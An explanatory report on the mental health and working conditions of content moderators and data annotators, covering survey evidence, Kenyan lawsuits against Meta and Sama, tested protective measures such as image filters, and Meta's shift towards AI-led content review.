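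Burnout is a combination of emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Researchers often measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which scores the three separately. The surveys described below did not measure burnout, so they cannot show how common it is among moderators.

In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and their colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Some had intrusive thoughts of abuse during sex with their partners, and a couple avoided children. Others had learned to shut down their emotions, then worried about what that revealed about them. Several moderators at first said the job did not affect them, but each gave examples of difficulties when asked further, so a short questionnaire could miss such people.

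### A survey at one company

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the about 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Most were men, and most lived in Asia. Their average age was about 30.

Almost a quarter (24.4%) had moderate to severe distress, another 24.4% scored in the healthy range, and the rest were in between. About a third (33.75%) scored 13 or above, the level associated with depression. On a separate scale, 28.8% had low wellbeing.

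Over a quarter of the moderators saw distressing content daily. They scored about 4.5 points higher on CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On the trauma scale, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that harm increases with exposure. But scores seem to rise only with daily exposure, since moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with less.

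Distress varied among moderators with daily exposure. Based on the published counts, 16 of these 46 moderators (35%) had healthy or low distress scores, compared with 75 of the other 114 (66%).

Whether the company's average score of 10.69 is high depends on the comparison group. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 among adults in general. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of African moderators, gives 9.9 for the general population, which would put the company's moderators close to average. Students may be a fairer comparison for a young workforce, and 17.2% of those in a British study had moderate to severe distress.

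Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's tailored support for moderators may be the reason. Another possible reason is that answering complaints all day is worse than reviewing posts, especially at a company where 44% of moderators saw distressing content less than once a month or never.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

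In an earlier anonymous online survey by the same research group, 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress and 47.6% scored 13 or above. Anyone with the link could answer, and people with symptoms may have been more willing to respond. The company survey is less open to this problem. The true share at the company would be about 20% if none of the roughly 40 people who did not respond had moderate to severe distress, and about 40% if all of them did.

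The higher figures in the earlier survey could reflect time in the job as well as self-selection. Its respondents had been moderators for more than four years on average, compared with less than two at the company. Both surveys may also have missed people who left because of distress. The company survey covered only current staff, so it could understate the harm even if everyone had answered.

Both surveys measured moderators only once, after they had started the job, and neither had a comparison group of similar people in other jobs. This makes cause and effect hard to separate. Moderators decided for themselves which content was distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of it distressing, so symptoms could partly explain the reported exposure.

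People can score high on a symptom questionnaire without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave 19 American moderators a PTSD questionnaire and an interview with a trained clinical assessor. Five (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but only one (5.3%) met the criteria for PTSD in the interview. The sample is small, so the true ratio between these figures could be quite different, but the gap is a reason not to read questionnaire results as rates of illness.

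The same caution applies to the study's larger sample of 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Across this sample, 25.9% met the criteria for likely PTSD. In one place the paper says that about half did, but that figure, 47.8%, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

The table compares how many people scored above the cut-offs for depression. PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire, so its results are not directly comparable with those from CORE-10.

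| Group | People | Measure and cut-off | Share above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators at one company | 160 | CORE-10, 13 or more | 33.75% |
| Earlier anonymous survey | 167 | CORE-10, 13 or more | 47.6% |
| International moderators | 166 | PHQ-9, 10 or more | 48.5% |
| US moderators | 19 | PHQ-9, 10 or more | 42.1% |
| US data labellers and technical support staff | 26 | PHQ-9, 10 or more | 30.8% |

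### Learning fear by watching

Gauthier and colleagues propose a way that images could cause trauma symptoms in someone who was never in danger. In ordinary fear learning, a person links a frightening event with cues such as a place or a sound, and the cues later set off fear and memories by themselves. In social fear learning, a person forms the link by watching someone else get hurt, which a moderator may do hundreds of times. For example, someone who sees a serious crash on television may start to avoid the junction where it happened, which is useful if the junction is dangerous.

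This fits what some moderators describe. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed a South African woman who gave up the evening walks she used to enjoy and stopped using Uber after removing videos of men attacking women. But fear learned by watching is less likely to cause lasting illness than fear learned from direct danger, and only about 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD.

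Gauthier and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. They measured empathy, which should strengthen this kind of learning, but it did not reliably predict PTSD symptoms in either sample.

Their study is more useful for its comparison group, which most research on moderators lacks. The 19 American moderators and 26 people in data labelling or technical support had similar ages, incomes and working hours. In interviews, the moderators averaged 5.61 on a PTSD scale that runs to 80, and the comparison group averaged 0.04. Part of this gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Every moderator met that condition, but only one person in the comparison group did, and the others appear to have counted as zero. On the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly.

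The paper also reports that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, and the difference had disappeared three months later. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, but some of these episodes may have come before the job. The comparison group had more problems with alcohol.

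The hours a day people spent on distressing content did not predict their symptoms, but moderators in the study typically spent around four hours or less, so there was little variation to reveal an effect. Worse workplace culture was associated with more severe depression in both samples. The strongest predictor was negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", but these are so close to the symptoms of depression that they are weak evidence about its cause.

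### Moderators in Africa

Conditions vary much more between countries than within one company. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. Nearly all had worked for outsourcing firms that moderate content for Meta or TikTok. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied.

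Fifty-five percent scored 20 or above. The company's figure of 24.4% also includes people with moderate scores below 20, so the true gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

Differences in recruitment probably explain some of the gap. The researchers advertised in moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances, and 62% of respondents had already left the job. Two-thirds said they had seen distressing content several times a day.

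Among the former Meta moderators, 78% scored 20 or above. The paper gives 47% for TikTok, but judging by its counts, that figure covers only former TikTok moderators, and the share for all TikTok moderators was 38%. The survey included no current Meta moderators, because the researchers feared that the moderators' employer might be watching them, so it is fairer to compare only former staff (78% and 47%). Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the platform made no reliable difference.

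Respondents in the study also rated how often they saw harmful content on a seven-step scale, and each step up was associated with a CORE-10 score 0.9 points higher. The difference between the lowest and highest steps would be about 5.4 points, roughly half the gap between the African moderators and those at the company. This estimate may be too low, because the calculation also adjusted for drug and medication use, which exposure itself may increase. Even so, it suggests that exposure explains only part of the gap.

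Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret as lasting damage from the work. The extra distress was concentrated among former moderators without a job, who scored 3.7 points higher than current moderators and 4.1 points higher than former moderators who had found other work. Unemployment may have caused the extra distress, or the distress may have made it harder to find work. Scores did not fall reliably with time since leaving, which gives some support to the idea of lasting harm.

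### How employment terms add to the harm

Platforms often hire moderators through outsourcing companies. OSHwiki separates the risks of the content itself from those of computerised management and insecure employment. The African interviews show how these risks combine.

Some job advertisements described the work as customer service or translation, and moderators learned what it involved only after they had moved to another country. Several said their employers had let their work permits expire. One was afraid whenever he saw a police officer, and others could not visit their families. Low pay also made it hard to see a counsellor outside the company.

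Managers measured how much of the time moderators were using the system. One moderator said that when he finished his 20 videos for the hour early, he had to keep refreshing an empty queue so that his figures did not drop. Measuring activity this way penalises moderators for the slack that keeps queues short and takes away time in which they could recover.

Secrecy is another source of strain. Non-disclosure agreements barred moderators from saying which platform they worked for or what they had seen. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, people who had told fewer others about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Talking may protect people, or people who are already depressed may talk less. In either case, forbidding moderators to talk about their work removes a common source of support.

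*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers in which moderators in Kenya say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues in other countries earned $18 to $20. The companies deny the moderators' claims and say they had professionals on site to look after staff's mental health.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

In December 2024 lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Nairobi filed medical reports with Kenya's employment court. CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist and head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other mental health conditions. The moderators had worked for Sama, an outsourcing company contracted by Meta.

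According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, Kanyanya examined 140 moderators about a year after they stopped the work. He wrote that many were "still in a precarious emotional state".

A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire. But Kanyanya examined people who were suing for compensation, and judging by the reported numbers, nearly all of them received a diagnosis. This cannot be a typical rate for moderators. He also saw them after they had lost their jobs, and in many cases their right to work in Kenya, so he could not separate the effects of the videos from those of dismissal.

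The number is important despite the selection. Sama's moderation centre cut more than 200 jobs when it closed, so 140 people would be a large share of its staff even if everyone else was well.

### Where the litigation stands

The Kenyan courts have so far ruled mainly on whether the moderators can sue Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. More than 180 of Sama's other moderators brought a second case in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Their lawyers say the dismissals were punishment for organising, while Meta and Sama called them redundancies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*.

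Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 the employment court ruled that Meta was their "principal" employer, the German broadcaster DW reported. Nothias, of New York University, writes in an overview of the cases that one reason was that the moderators used Facebook's own software to review posts. The court also said that Meta should provide them with medical and psychological care. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

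Meta responded to earlier complaints about conditions in Kenya by saying it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline.

Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that the employment court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions. By April it had combined the cases, which now involved 187 former moderators, and it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the work made the moderators ill. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter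 regulation of outsourcing.

### Settlements and rulings elsewhere

In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD on the job, according to a report by Casey Newton that Spence and Bifulco cite. Moderators have also sued Microsoft. A settlement pays moderators without a court deciding what caused their illness, so the amount does not measure the harm.

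Spence and DeMarco cite a 2024 ruling by a Spanish court that a Facebook moderator's mental trauma was work-related. This is a finding about cause, but it concerns one person and doesn't show how common such harm is.

Employers have acknowledged the risk too. Newton reported in 2020 that YouTube moderators had to sign a statement saying they understood the job could give them PTSD. Such a warning gives people a chance to refuse the work, which some of the African moderators say they never had. It may also help an employer argue later that the moderators accepted the risk.

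### Annotators and their conditions

Even annotators who never see disturbing material can have insecure jobs. The best-known US figures come from a survey of 160 data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, so their report is advocacy. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

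Only 30% of workers said they were paid for time spent waiting at their computers for tasks, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting. Three unpaid hours a week reduce pay of $15 an hour to about $13.60. Eight, which a quarter of the workers exceeded, reduce it to about $11.80. Among workers whose tasks had an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

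The report argues that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is plausible for insecurity and lack of control, but not for pay if the Kenyan claim of $2.20 an hour is right. American workers also differ greatly. More than half of the data labellers and technical support staff whom Gauthier and colleagues studied in the Seattle area earned over $90,000 a year. The union's figures probably describe low-paid contract workers better than annotators in general, and they do not measure mental health.

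Other annotators see the same kind of material as moderators. Sama's staff in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which used them to make ChatGPT safer. In August 2026 Muthoni reported a new lawsuit by 30 people who had worked for Sama on Meta's AI, partly with recordings from Meta's smart glasses. One said that all the material he received on his first day was sexual, that his job description hadn't mentioned this, and that when he protested, Sama responded with a non-disclosure agreement. No court has tested these allegations.

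Documents in the case describe a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. In January 2026 the schedule was due to lengthen to 8 hours and 26 minutes, with break time cut to 30 minutes. The jobs were also insecure. In April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

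### Which reviewers face which risks

Job titles are a poor guide to what reviewers see. A moderator who handles spam may have an easier day than an annotator who labels abuse for an AI company. One moderator Spence and Bifulco interviewed said fewer colleagues left teams dealing with bullying or election misinformation than teams dealing with more traumatic material.

| Reviewers | Disturbing content | Pressures from the job | Evidence of harm |
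|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators of violence and abuse | Often daily | Targets, surveillance and secrecy, often with insecure contracts | Surveys, interviews and the Kenyan diagnoses |
| Moderators of spam or misinformation | Less often | Much the same | Little separate evidence |
| Annotators of violence and abuse | Often | Secrecy and insecure contracts | Mostly allegations and journalism |
| Annotators of ordinary material | Rarely | Low pay, unpaid waiting and short time limits | Survey of conditions, little on health |
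| Remote assistance agents | Occasionally, after a crash | Speed, and in some companies long or night shifts | No published figures from the companies |

The distinction also affects what an employer should change. Cutting a moderator's time on violent videos should reduce exposure, but it would not resolve an expired work permit. Better pay would help someone who depends on public assistance without stopping intrusive memories.

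Legal protection depends on a reviewer's contract as well as the risk. A 2024 EU directive requires digital labour platforms to assess whether automated monitoring harms their workers' mental health. But EU workplace safety law generally does not cover the self-employed, according to OSHwiki, and many reviewers are freelancers. A freelancer who develops trauma symptoms from the same videos as an employee may be unable to get the symptoms recognised as work-related.

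## Which protections for reviewers have been shown to work

Legal recognition of trauma as work-related helps reviewers only after they become ill. An employer can act earlier by showing them fewer disturbing items, making those items less upsetting or teaching them to cope. It can also offer treatment to those who develop symptoms anyway. Most of the controlled experiments concern altered images and text. There is much less research on the simplest measure, showing each reviewer fewer disturbing items.

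### Fewer exposures

Platforms can reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful images by not sending the same image for review twice. When a moderator decides that an image breaks the rules, software can store a short code computed from the image, called a hash, and remove later uploads with the same or a very similar code. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists hashes among the methods platforms use to moderate without a person.

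If 300 of a moderator's 1,000 daily posts are copies of images that somebody has already judged, automatically matching them to the originals spares the moderator 300 views. It would take a trial to show how much this improves moderators' health. Matching doesn't reduce the number of new images moderators must view, and it repeats the first reviewer's mistakes on every copy. It also suits edge cases poorly, because the same photograph can appear in a news report and in a terrorist's own post.

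*The People Behind the Screens*, a June 2025 report by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, describes companies that increased moderators' exposure to disturbing material. Moderators who made a mistake had to watch the same material again until they judged it correctly. The report draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers.

Rotation, in which staff take turns on the worst queue, leaves the total number of views unchanged. If every violent video does the same harm, rotation only shares the harm more fairly, but if harm rises steeply once exposure becomes daily, rotation also reduces the total harm. The survey by Spence and DeMarco points towards the second possibility, because only moderators with daily exposure scored clearly worse than the rest.

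If one member of a team of five handled violent content every day and the others rarely saw it, the survey's averages suggest that person would score about 4.7 points higher than the others on the distress scale. If all five took one day a week instead, each would score about 0.2 points higher than someone who rarely sees such content, or one point in total across the team. This is a rough guess, because the moderators were not randomly assigned to queues and the true gap between daily and less frequent exposure could be from 0.6 to 8.4 points. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and mandatory breaks but tested neither.

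There is also no tested figure for a safe number of hours of exposure. The study by Gauthier and colleagues cannot provide one because its moderators' daily hours varied too little.

Limits on exposure can fail if they cost workers money. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off extreme content in their software, but that they then received few or no tasks and no pay for that time. In another team, a leader gave all the sexually explicit material to the worker they thought was best at reviewing it. Software that assigns cases by predicted accuracy could do the same unless it also limits each person's exposure.

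### Altered images

Employers can also keep an item in the queue but change how it looks or sounds. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, lists greyscale, blurring, blocked faces, muted audio and control over video speed among the methods that researchers have explored.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blur on moderators doing real reviews. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then 76 of them reviewed images in greyscale and 37 reviewed blurred images for another two weeks. They rated their positive and negative feelings after each period. According to Lewitzka and colleagues' summary of the trial, positive feelings increased with greyscale and decreased with blur, while negative feelings did not change reliably with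 either. Moderators said greyscale softened the images but blur was frustrating to work with.

The trial studied working moderators, which most later experiments did not. But everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the greyscale group's mood could have improved because the content was milder in the second fortnight or because the moderators expected to feel better. Expectation does not easily explain why mood got worse with blur. The trial was also probably too small to detect a modest change in negative feelings.

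Lewitzka and colleagues avoided order effects by giving each person only one format. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 309 people to ordinary, greyscale or blurred versions of 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after judging the images. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

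Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. For both measures, the results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the filters had no effect than if they had one.

The estimates for intrusive memories are less precise. People who saw blurred images reported about 42% more intrusive memories than people who saw ordinary images, but the true figure could be from 6% fewer to 112% more. For greyscale, the estimate was 13% more, with a range from 25% fewer to 69% more. Blur is therefore unlikely to prevent many intrusive memories, but greyscale could still reduce them moderately.

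One possible explanation is that people imagine what a filter hides. Those who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the details, averaging 3.8 out of 4. The experiment did not test whether this effort made the images more upsetting.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Of these, 255 kept the ordinary images, 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. Half of those who kept the ordinary images said they wanted to judge accurately. Mood and anxiety again changed by similar amounts with or without a filter, and both groups averaged about nine intrusive memories in five minutes. Those who had chosen a filter found their memories more distressing, perhaps because people who are easily upset are more likely to want one.

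Even so, about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said the filter made the images or the task less upsetting. An employer who only asked staff whether the filters helped would probably conclude that they did.

Filters that people can adjust for each image may work better than fixed ones. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which mock moderators who could set the blur with a slider felt more positive afterwards than people who saw ordinary images. A fixed blur had no such benefit, and heavier fixed blur made people less accurate. Adjustable blur reduced neither accuracy nor speed.

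In the experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues, people correctly identified between 13.4 and 13.7 of 14 clear violations on average, whatever the format. This is weak evidence about edge cases because nearly everyone in earlier tests had agreed on those 14 images. The researchers had also replaced images or reduced the blur when people could not tell what they showed, and they excluded participants who got more than three of the 14 wrong. The accuracy check left out the ten debatable images, such as one of a knife held to a person's neck, where a hidden detail could change the answer.

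Moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to remove the blur from images to label them in enough detail. Removing it lowered their performance scores, so they often kept the blur filter off to meet their targets and got little protection from it.

The experiments give good reason to doubt that a fixed filter reduces distress from still images in a short session. They cannot rule out a benefit over months of work, and only about 6% of participants had any moderation experience. Neither experiment included video. Park and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people thought a filter that turned footage into a cartoon reduced their negative emotions. In the image experiments, however, perceived benefits did not match measured ones.

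### Altered text

A filter for hate speech has to change the words without hiding what the moderator needs to judge. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, which can cover the name of the targeted group with a grey box and use a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. For example, in a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", it replaced "downfall" with "embarrassing moment".

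The researchers divided 80 people into four groups of 20. Eleven had moderated before, for example in Facebook groups. Everyone judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful.

| Version of the comments | Average severity rating, 1 to 5 | Correct decisions | Hateful comments found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
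| Offensive phrases softened | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both changes, with originals available on a click | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

People who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, but they did not feel better. On a scale from −24 to 24, average mood in every group was between 10 and 12 before the task and between −0.3 and 2.7 afterwards, and fatigue rose in every group. The differences between groups could be due to chance, but with only 20 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.9 standard deviations. As with the image filters, many people thought the changes helped. Of those who saw softened phrases, 75% said the softening protected their wellbeing.

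The groups' accuracy did not differ reliably either. The paper reports a slight increase in the share of hateful comments found, but this could also be chance. The effect on time is much clearer, with softened text taking 44% longer to judge. At that rate, a moderator who now reviews 1,000 posts in eight hours would need about eleven and a half hours.

Rewriting is probably riskier for edge cases than these results suggest. Two of the researchers chose the paraphrases by hand, and the comments all made sense without the news article they responded to. A live system would not have paraphrases checked by hand, and a language model that does not recognise a new slur might turn it into something harmless. Some participants also said they decided mainly by the writer's choice of words, and softening a comment changes those words.

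### Mental techniques

Some guides for journalists advise people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested this on 202 people with a similar set of 32 images. The researchers asked 100 of the participants, chosen at random, to picture the glass, and reminded them three times during the task.

Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount whether or not people imagined the glass. Those who imagined it averaged 9.4 intrusive memories in five minutes, and the others averaged 9.9. The paper's title is a little too strong, because the memories were less vivid with the glass (4.8 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive.

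The researchers compared eight such qualities, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the differences in vividness and unwantedness remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this. The reminders also split the task into four blocks, while the other group saw the images without these pauses, so the pauses could explain part of the difference. The most important outcome is how distressing the memories were, and the technique did not reliably reduce this.

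The 40 people who said the glass helped became more anxious during the task than the 60 who said it did not. McDonough and colleagues suggest that people who found the images harder to bear had more reason to believe in the technique. They also found that the glass did not make people feel further from the images. Other ways of creating mental distance have better support. A meta-analysis of 100 studies found a medium-sized reduction in emotional responses. Those studies used material such as personal memories and imagined scenes, so these methods still need testing on moderators.

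Showing reviewers pleasant images or videos during breaks has produced conflicting results. Park and colleagues describe a study in which scenic or baby animal videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. But McDonough and colleagues report that stress increased among experienced moderators when Cook and colleagues showed them cute or awe-inspiring images during a simulated task.

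In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who usually dealt with stress by planning and acting on their problems had less distress and fewer trauma symptoms, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more of both. Distress may make planning harder and avoidance more tempting, so the survey does not show that training in planning would help. The paper contradicts itself on strategies for easing emotions, such as seeking support from others. It links them to less distress in one place and more in another.

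### A resilience programme without a comparison group

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gives its moderators paid time for sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system and managing their inner speech. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 of them and found no significant rise in secondary trauma. They call this a "protective effect", but the study had no comparison group, and all six authors worked for TaskUs.

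The study ran for 18 months, but only 131 moderators had scores for all three stages. These moderators had been in the job for an average of 2.3 months at the first stage and 13.6 months at the last, so the study followed them for about 11 months. The table gives their average scores.

| Measure | Possible range | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary trauma | 10–50 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
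| Burnout | 10–50 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others | 10–50 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience | 0–40 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Every measure got slightly worse from each survey to the next. Between the first survey and the last, burnout, satisfaction and resilience worsened by small but statistically significant amounts. Secondary trauma rose by about one point on average, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 2.7, so it may have increased about as much as burnout did.

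The other 180 moderators had no score for the third stage. They may have left the company, started too late or declined to answer, and the researchers could not tell which. The published averages imply a mean secondary trauma score of 22.3 for these 180 at the second survey, compared with 20.4 for those who stayed in the study. If some quit because of the work, the final results leave out people the programme failed to protect.

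Stable scores could also reflect who gets hired, because TaskUs screens applicants with a psychological test. Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators support to create a comparison group, so they compare their results with earlier studies of moderators elsewhere, who may have had different content, pay and managers. A company could introduce a new programme at its sites in random order, so that everyone eventually gets it and the sites still waiting for it serve as the comparison group.

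### Counselling and treatment

The evidence on counselling is mixed. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, 109 of the 159 moderators who answered the question had used their employer's wellbeing service. They had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who had not, but the two groups did not differ reliably in distress or general wellbeing. In an earlier survey by the same research group, using such services was not significantly linked to any of these measures.

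A single survey cannot show whether counselling works. Moderators in distress are more likely to seek help, which can make an effective service look ineffective. People with milder symptoms may also find it easier to book and keep attending sessions, which would make the service look better than it is. OSHwiki reports that access to counselling "mitigated some of these effects", but the survey shows only that people who used the service had fewer trauma symptoms.

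About 31% of surveyed moderators were at least somewhat worried about confidentiality, and they had more distress, more trauma symptoms and lower wellbeing than the rest. Fear of exposure may stop people from speaking openly to a counsellor. Distress could also make people more suspicious, or a manager who misuses private information could cause both. One moderator told UNI Global Union that the company therapist was "only there to assess if we're still fit to work". Whichever explanation is right, staff have good reason to hide symptoms from a counsellor who reports to management on their fitness to work.

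Moderators may value counselling for other reasons. In the same survey by Spence and DeMarco, 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. This is useful for employers to know, but it is not evidence of fewer symptoms.

Trauma-focused psychotherapy is an established treatment for PTSD, so a moderator with that diagnosis has good reason to seek it even without a trial on moderators. *AURA* also lists playing Tetris immediately after viewing disturbing content. The theory is that a visual game competes with the images while the memory is still forming.

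### Proposed workplace standards

UNI Global Union and moderators' unions have drawn up eight protocols for employers. OSHwiki recommends many similar measures and gives more detail on the daily work.

| Issue | UNI Global Union | OSHwiki |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Strict time limits on harmful content | Rotation, limits per hour, day or week, and freedom to skip some items without penalty |
| Pace of work | No productivity targets for extreme content | Frequent mandatory breaks |
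| Counselling | Available at all hours, with support for at least 24 months after a contract ends | Available at all hours, separate from HR, with follow-up after a contract ends |
| Checks on harm | Elected safety committees and regular audits | Mental health questionnaires and joint safety committees |
| Employment terms | Permanent contracts, living wages, protection for migrants and union rights | Extra pay for risk and recovery leave |

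Some of these measures, such as a living wage, need no trial because they are justified even if they do not reduce trauma symptoms. Both organisations also recommend blurring, but the experiments suggest that employers should offer it as an option and not count it as protection.

Several of the measures would reduce how many cases a team can handle. If moderators without speed targets spend 50% longer on each extreme post, the employer needs 50% more staff on that queue to keep up. Without the extra staff, harmful posts stay up longer or go unreviewed, and managers may press moderators to work faster again.

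TimesLIVE's *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025) reports that Telus, an outsourcing company, said it already complied with the demands, and that Meta said it audits companies to check that they provide the required on-site support. According to UNI Global Union, Telus's annual report lists unionisation as a business risk, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim. Meta's reported response doesn't address exposure limits, targets or pay.

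Teleperformance, another outsourcing company, signed an agreement with UNI Global Union in late 2022 committing it to respect workers' right to organise. Its moderators in Colombia have since secured a collective agreement, and by mid-2025 those in Portugal and Kenya were organising under the 2022 agreement. Because the sites are at different stages, researchers could compare moderators' health at each site before and after it adopts new conditions.

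## What changes when AI models take over part of the review

In 2025 and 2026, Meta and TikTok gave AI models much more of their review work. Meta uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can apply a written policy to a new post. When a model reviews a disturbing video in a moderator's place, the moderator avoids the nightmares it might cause. The overall effect on reviewers and the quality of decisions depends on which part of the work the model takes.

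### Four ways to divide the work

A model can filter the queue before anyone sees it. Meta has used language models to remove posts from its review queues when the models classify them with high confidence as breaking no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Moderators decide only on the remaining posts, so they never see a harmful post that the model wrongly clears.

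A model can also draft an answer for a person to confirm. On X, users can ask for a community note, a short piece of context attached to a post. An AI model drafts the note, and the user accepts it, suggests edits or writes a different one. Other contributors then rate the result, and X shows it only if people who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful, as the company's Wifredo Fernández told British MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). The raters are a useful safeguard against automation bias because they did not work on the draft, and a moderator who approves drafts alone under time pressure lacks that safeguard.

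Alternatively, a person decides first and a model checks the decision. Venire, the Reddit tool, does this when it recommends a panel because a moderator's decision differs from the one it predicts most of the team would make. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing images because people still look at every case.

When a model decides alone, people see the cases it handles only on appeal or in an audit. They also write the rules, test the model and make the decisions that the company considers too serious to automate. This arrangement saves the most labour and does the most to reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material, but it also leaves the fewest chances to notice a mistake.

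### Meta's change

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move towards models that decide alone. Over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The models would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and reviews in areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still train and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

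Changing tactics often create edge cases, so the plan gives models some of the difficult work as well as the routine work. Meta's early tests offer some support for this. One system recognised a stolen account from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a person. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Neither result shows how well the models judge sarcasm or reclaimed slurs.

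Meta says it switches to an AI model only after the model has consistently outperformed existing systems in all its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. By June 2026, AI was already doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline overstates the plan, because the 90% refers to review tasks, and only for certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars. Meta denies that money is the main reason and points to quality.

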